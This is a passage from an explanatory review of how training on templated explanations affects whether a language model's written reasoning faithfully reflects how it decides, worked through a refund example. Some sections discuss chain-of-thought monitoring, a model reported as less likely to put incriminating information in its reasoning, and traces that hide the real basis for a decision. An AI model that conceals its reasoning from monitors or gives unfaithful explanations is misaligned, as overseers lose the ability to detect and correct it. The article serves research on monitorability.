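# Templated Explanations as Training Data and Their Effect on the Transparency of Model Reasoning

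## What is a templated explanation, and what counts as transparent reasoning?

A templated explanation is a short text that gives reasons for an answer, written by a computer program that fills the gaps in a fixed pattern with the facts of one case. Researchers train language models on examples that each contain a question, a templated explanation and an answer, so that the model learns to produce the explanation along with the answer. These explanations are attractive as training data because a program can write thousands of them without an error. It is unclear whether training on them makes a model's written reasoning a more accurate account of how it reaches its answers, or only makes that reasoning more uniform.

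### Language models and written reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which sets its parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its output. They then fine-tune the model by adjusting the parameters on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example consists of a prompt and a target text, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the target, given the text before it.

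Models often do better on hard questions if they first write out some steps, called a chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of algebra problems. In the example, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find what share of the whole population has at least four. After the prompt "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. Writing out steps raised its accuracy on this set of problems from 28% to 43%. On seven other tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about four.

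Newer models, called reasoning models by developers, need no such prompt. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that developers explicitly train them to write a chain of thought and then an answer. This training is largely reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before an answer that earned a high reward. Developers can also supply the steps themselves. According to *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning uses pairs of problem and solution, while training for reasoning uses triples of problem, intermediate tokens and solution. A neutral word for the intermediate tokens is "trace". It covers text written by a person, a program or the model itself, and does not imply that the text contributed to the answer.

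### The refund example

Suppose that a shop's program decides refunds by a single rule, which is to refuse when the order is older than a limit. A customer asks for money back on day 41, and the program writes:

> The order is 41 days old. The limit is 30 days. 41 exceeds 30, so the refund is refused.

The pattern behind this text is:

> The order is AGE days old. The limit is LIMIT days. AGE COMPARISON LIMIT, so the refund is DECISION.

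The words in capitals are slots, whose content changes from order to order, and the other words are fixed. The program copies AGE from the order record and LIMIT from the shop's policy, sets COMPARISON to "exceeds" or "does not exceed" accordingly, and sets DECISION to match. For an order 12 days old, it writes that 12 does not exceed 30, so the refund is granted. Each explanation is instance-aligned, meaning that the program builds it from the facts of the order it accompanies, not from another order or a general remark about refunds.

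Now suppose the shop fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 of these decisions, including the explanations, and uses it in place of the program. The model reads the customer's whole record and produces the same three sentences. When the program wrote them, they were literally true, because the program compared two numbers and decided based on the result. The model has learned to write the sentences, but we can't tell from them whether it also decides by comparing those numbers.

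Published experiments use similar templates. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small models on questions about events that overlap in time, such as who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University. Their template first names the temporal relation in the question (here "during"), continues with the fixed words "I need to use the following facts to answer the question", and ends with the relevant sentence from the passage, that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A rule-based procedure fills the two slots, one for the relation and one for the supporting facts, so the traces are correct by construction and the researchers can check each slot in the model's output.

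### Four properties of a trace

People who call a model's reasoning transparent may mean any of four things, and a trace can have some of them without the others.

A trace is valid if every step is correct for the problem it accompanies. Anyone with the order record and the shop's policy can check this without knowing anything about the model. An invalid trace can still lead to the right answer. If the model writes "The order is 41 days old. The limit is 14 days. 41 exceeds 14, so the refund is refused", the decision agrees with the shop's policy but the stated limit is false. Bhambri and colleagues give an example from a model they deliberately fine-tuned on incorrect traces. The model named the wrong temporal relation, cited a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959, and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

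Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning process that determined the model's answer, a definition that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes from earlier work. Suppose the customer records also contain a flag for people who return many goods, and the model has come to refuse anyone who has it. A flagged customer asks for a refund on day 41. The model produces the usual three sentences, all of them true, and the refusal is correct under the policy. The trace is valid but unfaithful, because the flag determined the answer. The model would have refused the same customer on day 12, and it would have paid a customer without the flag on day 41.

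The flagged customer who comes on day 12 does not fit the template, which has no slot for customer status. If the model keeps to the template and still refuses, it must either put something false in a slot, such as an age of 41 days, or write that 12 does not exceed 30 and refuse anyway. A careful reader can see that something is wrong in either case, but if the customer comes on day 41, the explanation shows no sign of a problem.

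A trace that comes before the decision may not have caused it. Lanham and colleagues point out that the conclusion may already be settled when the model begins to write. They call such reasoning post-hoc, and add that it can still be faithful. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg regard any explanation as an approximation that loses information, and they prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs. If the shop's model uses the flag when there is one and compares the dates otherwise, the same three sentences are faithful for most customers and unfaithful for a minority.

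*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a model's output and the user's input. In this sense, a trace that states the correct age and limit is faithful regardless of how the model used them. In the refund example, this agreement counts as part of validity.

The invalid trace with the 14-day limit may well be faithful. If the model has learned a limit of 14 days and does compare the order's age with it, the trace accurately describes a mistake, and the shop can learn from it that orders between 15 and 30 days old will get the wrong decision.

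Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. The refund sentences are plausible in every version above because they are short, give figures and appeal to a rule. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because people who could tell by reading whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in that case. Researchers must therefore use indirect tests to assess faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem, since they rest on different assumptions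 and can disagree.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's relevant behaviour from its written reasoning. The monitor may be a person, a program or another model. Under OpenAI's definition, monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model. A more capable monitor can infer more from the same reasoning trace, but some models write traces that contain little any monitor can use. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines the term more broadly and includes a system's actions and outputs as evidence.

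Monitorability and faithfulness usually go together, but an explanation can help with monitoring without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who see the highlights get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Similarly, if the shop's model happened to write "denied" instead of "refused" whenever it acted on the flag, a monitor who had noticed the pattern could pick out those customers from traces that never mention the flag.

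Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, split monitorability into two components that a language model can score. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The refund trace for the flagged customer on day 41 should score well on both, since anyone can follow its reasoning to a refusal. But a trace can score well and still omit a hidden reason, if the stated reason leads to the same output. Emmons and colleagues propose their scores to complement tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

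### Two expectations about training

The hopeful expectation is that training on true, checkable explanations will teach a model to reason by them. Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so when the model reaches the decision, "41 exceeds 30" is already part of its input. In the training data, those words always come before "refused". The model could therefore get the decision right by taking it from the comparison, and if it does, the stated reason is the actual reason.

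Some evidence is hopeful. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared ways of training models that read images as well as text. Models fine-tuned on a teacher model's explanations produced explanations that were grounded in the image 79.3% of the time on average, against 61.5% with no training and 67.6% with a reward for correct answers alone. The gain was uneven, and the answer-only reward worked better for one of the models. Groundedness is also closer to validity than to faithfulness, because it measures whether the explanation matches the image. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant, though it did not use templates. It treats the chain of thought as something a model learns under the pressures of training, and reports that a suitable training objective can make it more informative to a monitor.

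The sceptical expectation is based on the training target. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target tokens, and the model can do well by copying the age and the limit from the record into their slots while working out the decision from the same record by some other route. As long as the flag and the 30-day rule agree in the training data, both routes fit it equally well. We can be certain only that the model has learned a way of writing. Jacovi and Goldberg made a version of this point in 2020 about systems in which a separate component learns from example explanations to write about the model's decision. They wrote that plausibility dominates in such a system and nothing guarantees faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the concern to large language models in general and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful explanations.

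Kambhampati and colleagues go further and object to calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking" at all. They accept that models often perform better after training on traces, and speculate that the extra tokens help the model fit the solutions. But they doubt that the prompt and trace together lead to the solution in any logical way that a user could follow. If they are right, better accuracy after training on explanations is not evidence that the model uses them as reasons. The accuracy gain also varies by task. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that explanations help considerably on some difficult tasks, but on simpler ones they help less or even distract the model.

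The refund decision is simple, which favours the sceptic. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. On sufficiently hard tasks, the model must use the text as working memory because it cannot carry a long series of steps in its internal computation. On other tasks, it may still tend to write down its reasons. A model can compare 41 with 30, or look up a flag, without writing anything, so only the second reason applies to the refund decision, and fine-tuning on a template changes that tendency. The hopeful view is more likely to be right about a template for a long calculation.

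### Why developers read traces

The difference between a true account and a uniform one matters in practice because developers now use traces to oversee their models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it has become common for a language model to review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of complete records of the model's work, including chains of thought, among the protections for internal use. Korbak and colleagues consider such monitoring worthwhile even though traces are incomplete, because a partial account can still expose some misconduct.

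The same two publications report that this source of evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there, and Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties behind monitorability are declining in the models they test. Training data appears to be one cause, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. This finding does not directly apply to templates, which come from programs rather than models, but templates prescribe the wording of a trace more strictly than most other training data. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly shaping the chain of thought,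 including by training it to use valid steps or keep to a certain style, might make it less faithful, though they allow that it might also make models reason more safely.

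## Where do the explanations used in training come from?

A rationale is a text that gives reasons for an answer and accompanies that answer in training data. Developers get rationales from programs, from language models and from people. The choice affects how much the wording varies and how sure a developer can be that the content is correct. The main sources, roughly from the most rigid to the least, are:

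| Source | What guarantees correctness | Main cost | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log of an algorithm or program | The log records what the program did | Designing a log format; very long texts | Tasks that no program can carry out |
| Solution kept by a problem generator | The generator builds the problem and its solution together | A new generator for each type of problem | Questions that people ask in their own words |
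| Rule-based breakdown of a question | The rules and the labelled data they draw on | New rules for each type of question | Questions whose form no rule recognises |
| Template filled from a database record | The record | A complete record of every case | Anything missing from the record |
| Program output reworded by a language model | The log, plus a check that the rewording agrees with it | Running a large model on every log | Tasks that no program can carry out |
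| Free text from a stronger "teacher" model | Nothing, unless developers filter the texts | Running the teacher and the filters | Tasks that the teacher does badly |
| Human writing | The writer's care and later review | Wages and review | Long calculations; very large datasets |

### Logs and generated solutions

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write out the intermediate steps of an algorithm before the answer. They called this part of the output a scratchpad. For the sum 29 + 57, the training text follows the method taught in schools, with the carried digit after "C":

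```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models trained on answers alone failed completely on the longer sums. Among models trained to write out the steps in a scratchpad, larger ones did better. Nye and colleagues also trained the scratchpad models further to answer directly, and found no significant benefit from the earlier training. The gain therefore seems to depend on writing the steps at test time, though this result doesn't show whether the model needs the content of the steps or only the extra computation.

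A program that generates problems can also generate the steps that solve them. In one study, a generated problem asks for the value of −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and the scratchpad lists the terms as −7, 7 and 5 before giving the total, 5. After fine-tuning on 10,000 such problems, a model got 50.7% right with the terms and 31.8% without them. Later researchers have used generated solutions to mazes and grade-school mathematics problems.

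Someone still has to design the steps for each new task. To avoid this, Nye and colleagues used logs of ordinary Python programs being run. Each log alternates between the line that the computer runs and the values of the variables after it. For example, a line that doubles `v0` appears between a state where `v0` is 6 and one where it is 12. The log is correct even if the program is not, because it only records what the program did. The researchers could therefore add logs of 17,000 programs that a model had written, without checking whether the programs solved their problems. This raised the share of test tasks on which the model predicted every output correctly from 5.1% to 17.3%. For a model that predicted outputs directly, adding the same programs without logs lowered the share from 10.3% to 5.1%. With two further datasets, the model trained on logs reached 26.6%.

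Length was the main limit, because the model could write at most 512 tokens and only 212 of the 500 test tasks had logs that fitted. *Show Your Work* guarantees only the log in the training data, not the one that the trained model writes. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a scratchpad keeps earlier results available for later steps but does not check that each step follows from the last.

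### Rules and records

When a task has no algorithm whose steps can be logged, rules can split the question into parts. Bhambri and colleagues do this for questions about overlapping events, such as the one about Morus Hasratyan. Their rules work because the questions cover a narrow range of types. Other researchers have used question breakdowns written by programs to train larger, pretrained models.

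A database record can supply the facts directly, as the order record does in the refund example. For *CLEVR-X*, Salewski and Koepke (2022) used computer-generated pictures that each come with a scene graph, a record of the objects in the picture. Each picture contains three to ten objects that differ in size, colour, material and shape (*The Illusion of Competence*, 2024). Salewski and Koepke derived several explanations for each question from the scene graphs, so the explanations are correct by construction, and a user study confirmed that they were also complete and relevant. Ordinary photographs have no such record, so for questions about them researchers have relied on explanations from people, which range from a plain description of the image to detailed reasoning.

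### Human explanations and their patterns

The best-known collection of human rationales, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), is older than the scratchpad work. It added explanations to 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

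The researchers hired 6,325 workers through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and tried to prevent careless answers. Workers had to highlight the words that mattered for the label, then write an explanation using at least half of those words and some of their own. The web page rejected explanations that were shorter than three tokens or copied either sentence.

Many workers still used a formula, copying both sentences in full into "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]" for neutral pairs or "[first sentence] implies [second sentence]" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues considered these explanations uninformative because they restate the label without giving a reason. They listed the formulas, searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten edits of one, and had the matches, 11% of the total, rewritten. The final error rate was 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment,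 where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons or repeated the sentence.

The explanations that passed this filter were also formulaic. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) needed a way to turn an explanation into one that contradicts it, and found that most of the explanations followed patterns tied to the label. Explanations for entailment took forms such as "X is a type of Y", those for neutral "not all X are Y", and those for contradiction "cannot be X and Y at the same time". The thesis lists 28 such patterns, some with alternative wordings. Nobody had imposed them, and Camburu attributes them to the task itself. Only 2.6% of the explanations in the test set contained no negation and matched no pattern.

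That figure somewhat exaggerates how uniform the explanations are. One of the patterns is "X is Y", which fits much ordinary English, and any explanation containing "not" counted even if it matched nothing on the list. But Camburu and colleagues had already found other evidence of regularity. A model given only the explanation, without either sentence of the pair, could predict the label correctly 96.83% of the time. The workers' phrasing nearly always revealed the label, even though an explanation such as "A woman is a person" could in principle support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the sentences.

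An explanation that follows a fixed pattern can still be informative, depending on what fills the pattern. "X implies Y" appears both on the list of formulas that the researchers filtered out and on the later list of patterns in the explanations they kept. When X and Y are two whole sentences, the explanation is useless, but "dog implies animal" gives a reader the fact on which the label depends.

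### Measuring rigidity

A set of explanations is rigid to the extent that someone could predict its text without knowing the case. One measure is the share of fixed words. The refund explanation for day 41 has 19 words. Six of them fill slots (41 and 30 twice each, "exceeds" and "refused"), and the other 13, or 68%, are fixed.

This count requires the template, which human and teacher-written texts don't have. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) estimates the share from the texts alone. Researchers shuffle the data so that questions no longer match their answers, fine-tune a model on the mismatched pairs, and see which tokens it predicts better than before. The method classes these tokens as boilerplate, since the model can predict them without the right question, and the rest as reasoning. These names can be misleading, because an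 argument may depend on tokens classed as boilerplate. In the refund text, the argument depends on "exceeds" and "refused", but the method would probably class both as boilerplate. The first "41" has to come from the customer's record, but once a model has written "41" and "30", it can predict both words whoever the customer is.

Another measure is how many distinct patterns there are and how evenly the data is spread across them. All 10,000 refund explanations share one pattern. By contrast, *FineInstructions* (2026) reports that no template produced more than 0.09% of the instructions it generated for models to follow. *Facts in Stats* (2025) measures the share of the available templates in which each fact appears. If the shop had ten wordings and wrote up every order in two of them, the value would be 0.2. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*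 (2025) counts the different combinations of main verb and object in teacher-written rationales.

The slot fills can be repetitive even if the patterns are not. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) warns that a templated dataset can look large and still be redundant if the generator keeps choosing the same few names. It checks for this by lining up each text with its template and counting the distinct fills for each slot.

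The order and number of steps can vary even when the wording follows a fixed format. Every line of a Python log has the same format, but a loop that runs ten times leaves a longer log than one that runs twice, and a different input can make the program take another branch. The refund template always produces the same three sentences in the same order. A log may therefore vary more from case to case than the template's output, even if its format is stricter.

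### Why developers loosen program output

Training on raw logs can harm a model's general reasoning. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, compared several ways of using about 15,000 program runs. Their raw logs resemble those of the scratchpad work. For a program that converts 100 to base 7, the log shows the input shrink from 100 to 14 to 2 and the result grow from "2" to "20" to "202". A four-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on a range of reasoning tests before this training and 36.4% after fine-tuning on raw logs. Its score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to 3.1%. When a larger model first reworded the logs as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the average after fine-tuning was 58.5%. The facts came from the same runs, so the form of the text must account for most of the difference. *ExecVerify* (2026) cites an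 earlier finding that merely showing a model raw logs can make it worse at repairing programs.

A reworded log is less certain to be correct than the log itself. Jung and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for errors in the intermediate steps of 200 samples, and 91.5% passed, compared with 73.0% for explanations by a teacher model that saw the program but not its log. In one case, the teacher got one ordering of the letters "hrf" wrong in an intermediate step but gave the correct final list, so a filter that checks only answers would keep that explanation.

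The rewording prompt also tells the model to pretend that it has no log and is working through the code by itself. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which forbids any mention of the log and requires the model to follow the log even where it contains a mistake. The resulting text may be valid, but it is not a faithful account of how the model obtained the figures, because the model copied them from the log.

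Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, produced 2.6 million explanations by giving a language model a program, a question and two human-written examples, and asking it to trace the execution in words. For algorithms, the model also had to list the intermediate values in JSON, a strict data format, so that software could compare them with the log of the actual run and discard explanations that disagreed. For mathematical problems, which make up 45% of the collection, the software compared only the final result. The researchers then converted the JSON back into prose, because models trained on it gave inconsistent or malformed answers on some other tasks.

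Chen and colleagues also varied the inputs. They used a language model to rewrite programs in other styles, for example with a loop in place of a function that calls itself, and to write new questions about what happens midway through a run. Without these variations, the trained model's average score fell from 40.3% to 37.2% on algorithmic tests and from 30.6% to 27.6% on code, but only from 62.4% to 61.8% on mathematics. This is evidence that varying the programs and questions helps, but it is little evidence for varying the wording, which they support only with their experience with JSON.

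The FAIR CodeGen Team at Meta (2025) kept both forms in *CWM*. It logged more than 120 million Python functions in a strict format and had a language model reword logs into 75 million prose explanations. The team hoped that prose would transfer more easily to other kinds of reasoning. Prose can also skip the dull parts of a loop and include comments on what a step means, for example that it preserves the structure of a heap (a way of arranging data). The logs contain no such comments, and the team's check would not catch a false one because it compared only the final output with the log.

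Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, also found that models recognise the rigid format of programming-contest problems and try to recall memorised code instead of reasoning. They therefore retell each problem as a realistic exam question and base the explanation on the program's recorded values. Lin, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*, tie the explanation less closely to the program. One model turns a program into a word problem, and a model that has not seen the program solves it in prose, because models that could see the program tended to write poor or incorrect solutions. They keep a solution only if its answer matches the program's output and a language model judges its steps consistent with the code. This left 1.3 million examples from a smaller seed set and about 4.6 million generated programs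 that ran successfully.

Some developers are instead adopting templates. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) trained models to reason in a fixed structure before calling a software tool. The method scored 37.05% on one benchmark, compared with 35.85% for training on free-form reasoning and 35.72% for the baseline. The advantage is small, and rigid explanations may suit tool calls better than mathematics problems because tool calls already have a strict format.

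## What does training on a template reward?

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for one thing, which is giving high probability to each token of the target text. Call the question x, the trace r and the answer a. In the refund example, x is the customer's record and the shop's policy, r is the explanation up to "so the refund is", and a is the last word, "refused" or "granted". The probability of the whole text is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer once the trace is there. The loss, which training reduces, therefore has two terms:

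```
loss = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)
```

The first term is small when the model writes the template's text for this order, and the second is small when it then gives the right decision. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, split the training objective the same way. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, also treat the target as a rationale followed by an answer, and assert that training on long rationales "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". The formula doesn't guarantee this. The second term contains both x and r, so a model can reduce it by taking the answer from the trace, working it out again from the question, or mixing the two. If the trace and the answer agree in every training example, any of these can bring the term to zero.

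### Where the loss remains

The text for day 41 is about 30 tokens long, including punctuation and the markers that separate the explanation from the answer. One token is the answer, five are slots (41, 30, 41 again, "exceeds" and 30 again), and the other 24 are the same for every order. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how the loss changes during training. Losses are calculated with natural logarithms.

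| Tokens | Probability of each, early | Loss, early | Probability of each, later | Loss, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 fixed tokens | 0.5 | 16.6 | 0.999 | 0.024 |
| First "41" | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| "exceeds" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Other three slots | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| Answer, "refused" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 27.2 | | 0.835 |

Early in training, the fixed tokens make up about 61% of the loss. Once the model has learned to predict them, 83% of the remaining loss is on the first "41", because predicting it requires finding the age in the record. The limit is always 30, and the later numbers are copies of tokens a few words back. The answer accounts for 2.5% of the loss at first and 1.2% later. It is easy to predict because "exceeds" is always followed by "refused" in the training data, so the decision is effectively made inside the trace.

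*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured the loss on each token after fine-tuning on long free-form traces from two stronger models. Routine calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" had little loss. The tokens with the highest loss were mostly those that mark a logical transition or a change of direction. In a template, these transitions are fixed words, so a model soon predicts them perfectly and learns nothing more from them about which step should come next.

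Some researchers change how much each token counts in the training loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) criticises ordinary fine-tuning for weighting all tokens equally when only a few decide whether an answer is correct. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* reports a gain from giving more weight to whichever group of tokens, boilerplate or reasoning, still has the higher loss. One eight-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3 on four tool-use benchmarks with this method and 52.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues describe a method that leaves the rationale out of the loss altogether. Reweighting can make the answer count for more in training, but it doesn't favour one way of reaching the answer over another.

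### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose one model bases its decision on the words "41 exceeds 30" in its own trace, and another bases its decision on the customer's record instead. Both write the same explanation and give "refused" a probability of 0.99, so the loss on the answer is 0.010 for each. If someone stops each model just before the decision, changes the comparison to "12 does not exceed 30" and lets it continue, the first model writes "granted" and the second writes "refused". Without such an edit, their outputs are identical on orders like those in the training data.

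Even the model that relies on its trace may not be transparent. It could choose "exceeds" because the customer is flagged for returning many goods, and then correctly derive "refused" from "exceeds". The edit shows that the answer depends on the trace, but not why the model chose "exceeds".

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied which solution training finds. They trained small three-layer models from scratch on two million short calculations, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, using arithmetic that wraps around at 97. After training, they replaced the first number in the middle step at random and checked whether the answer changed. When the training data had no errors, the answer nearly always changed, so the models were using the step. The loss didn't require them to use it. The researchers attribute this to a preference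 for simple rules, since working from the middle step takes one operation, while working from the original problem takes two.

They then corrupted the middle step in some of the training examples but left the final answer correct. The models tolerated a little of this noise, but above a threshold they began to bypass the step and compute the answer directly from the problem. When the researchers made the original problem harder by using three operations, the models tolerated more noise before they switched.

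In one run, 1% of the problems and 10% of the middle steps contained an error. The model first learned the format, then followed the middle step. Later it became uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and eventually it ignored the step. With the error rates reversed, it kept following the step.

Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged fine-tuning may therefore reduce faithfulness, whereas Pengmei and colleagues recommend longer training so that traces and answers agree. In their experiments on comparing and sorting values, 12-layer models for a time gave right answers with wrong traces, but this gap later closed. The two results are compatible. The traces in the run described above contained errors, so the model could reduce its loss by learning not to rely on them, while Pengmei and colleagues trained on correct traces. They also measured only whether the trace and the answer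 were both right, and a model that ignores its trace can still get both right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that even with correct training data, the gap widens on problems harder than those in training.

For the refund template, a bias toward simple rules probably favours deriving "refused" from "exceeds", which is easier than comparing the two numbers again. But the same bias also affects the earlier step, where the model chooses "exceeds". If the flag predicts refusal well, looking it up may be simpler than comparing 41 with 30.

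### When a model needs its trace

Korbak and colleagues point out that a model must use its trace if the task is too hard to solve without one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything down. It treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a circuit can add separate pairs at the same time. Opaque serial depth counts only paths that do not pass through anything a person can interpret. If the tokens of the trace count as interpretable, the opaque serial depth of an ordinary language model is the depth of the computation that produces a single token.

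The definition assumes a fixed numerical precision and uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, as long as the circuit's size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that size limit, a giant lookup table could replace any long computation. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion parameters).

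Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more exactly which tokens count as interpretable. Their meanings must come from the model's original training on material that people can understand. For a standard model with L layers, internal vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, they give this approximation, with the logarithms rounded up:

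```
depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)
```

With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. In these circuits, one operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so comparing 41 with 30 adds one to the depth. Finding the two numbers in the record adds more, but the total should stay far below 6,880.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not change this depth, even if it teaches a model to skip written steps. A template can therefore affect how a model uses its capacity for unwritten computation, but not the capacity itself, which a change of architecture can affect. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability, though the cause is unclear.

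Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, and models may need a trace long before they reach it. Pengmei and colleagues tested this with chains of two lookups, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer is headquartered. The models knew the individual facts but had never seen them combined for the people and places in the test. Those trained on answers alone got none of these questions right, while those trained to write the intermediate result got all of them. For sorting three items, the scores were 18% without a trace and 92% with one. For choosing the largest or smallest of three values, which resembles the refund decision, they were 91% and 96%.

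The researchers also looked for internal states that were critical to the answer. In the models that wrote traces, they found a clear step-by-step dependence for the chains of lookups but not for comparing or sorting. This fits the idea that models rely on a trace more when the task requires it.

The trace must also contain a useful intermediate result before the answer, such as the employer's name in the chain of lookups. Only a template's slots can carry such a result, because its fixed words are the same in every case. A template such as "I have checked the order against the policy, so the refund is DECISION" would add tokens but no information about the order that the model could use.

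A trace may also help a model while it is learning and become unnecessary later. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how far extra information shortens the code needed to transmit a dataset's labels. On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, they marked the paragraphs that answered the parts of each question. The marks helped most at intermediate levels of loss and less as the loss fell further. They explain that, with enough data, models can learn the task from the original input and approach the same minimum loss without the marks.

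### What theory says about learning the steps

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes when correct traces teach a model a rule that it can apply for more steps than its training traces show. Each problem gives L examples of a linear relationship, from which the model must infer D hidden weights. The trace shows K steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly improves an estimate. The model is a single simplified attention layer with one trainable matrix, and the results hold in the limit where D, L and the number of training problems, M, all grow large together.

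The model learns the true rule if M(K − 1)/D is greater than both 1 and D/L, where M is the number of training problems, K is the number of steps in each trace, D is the number of weights, and L is the number of examples in each problem. As a rough illustration, with 100 weights and five-step traces, the model needs more than 25 training problems if each has more than 100 examples, and more than 50 if each has 50. Additional steps help only because they show the rule at work in different situations, so repetitive steps add little.

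With too little trace data, errors can build up as the model continues past the length it saw in training. If each problem also has few examples, adding traces can make the errors grow exponentially before it fixes them. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without duplicates. Such lists can't show whether the rule is to sort, or to remove duplicates and then sort. Templated explanations have the same weakness, because 10,000 correct ones may still fit more than one rule.

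This theory is about how a model learns to write correct steps, not whether it relies on them. Takanami and Pehlevan built their model to calculate each new step from the problem and its current estimate, and the last estimate is the answer. The model can't bypass its steps, so we can't learn from the theory when an ordinary language model would do so.

### Explanation first or answer first

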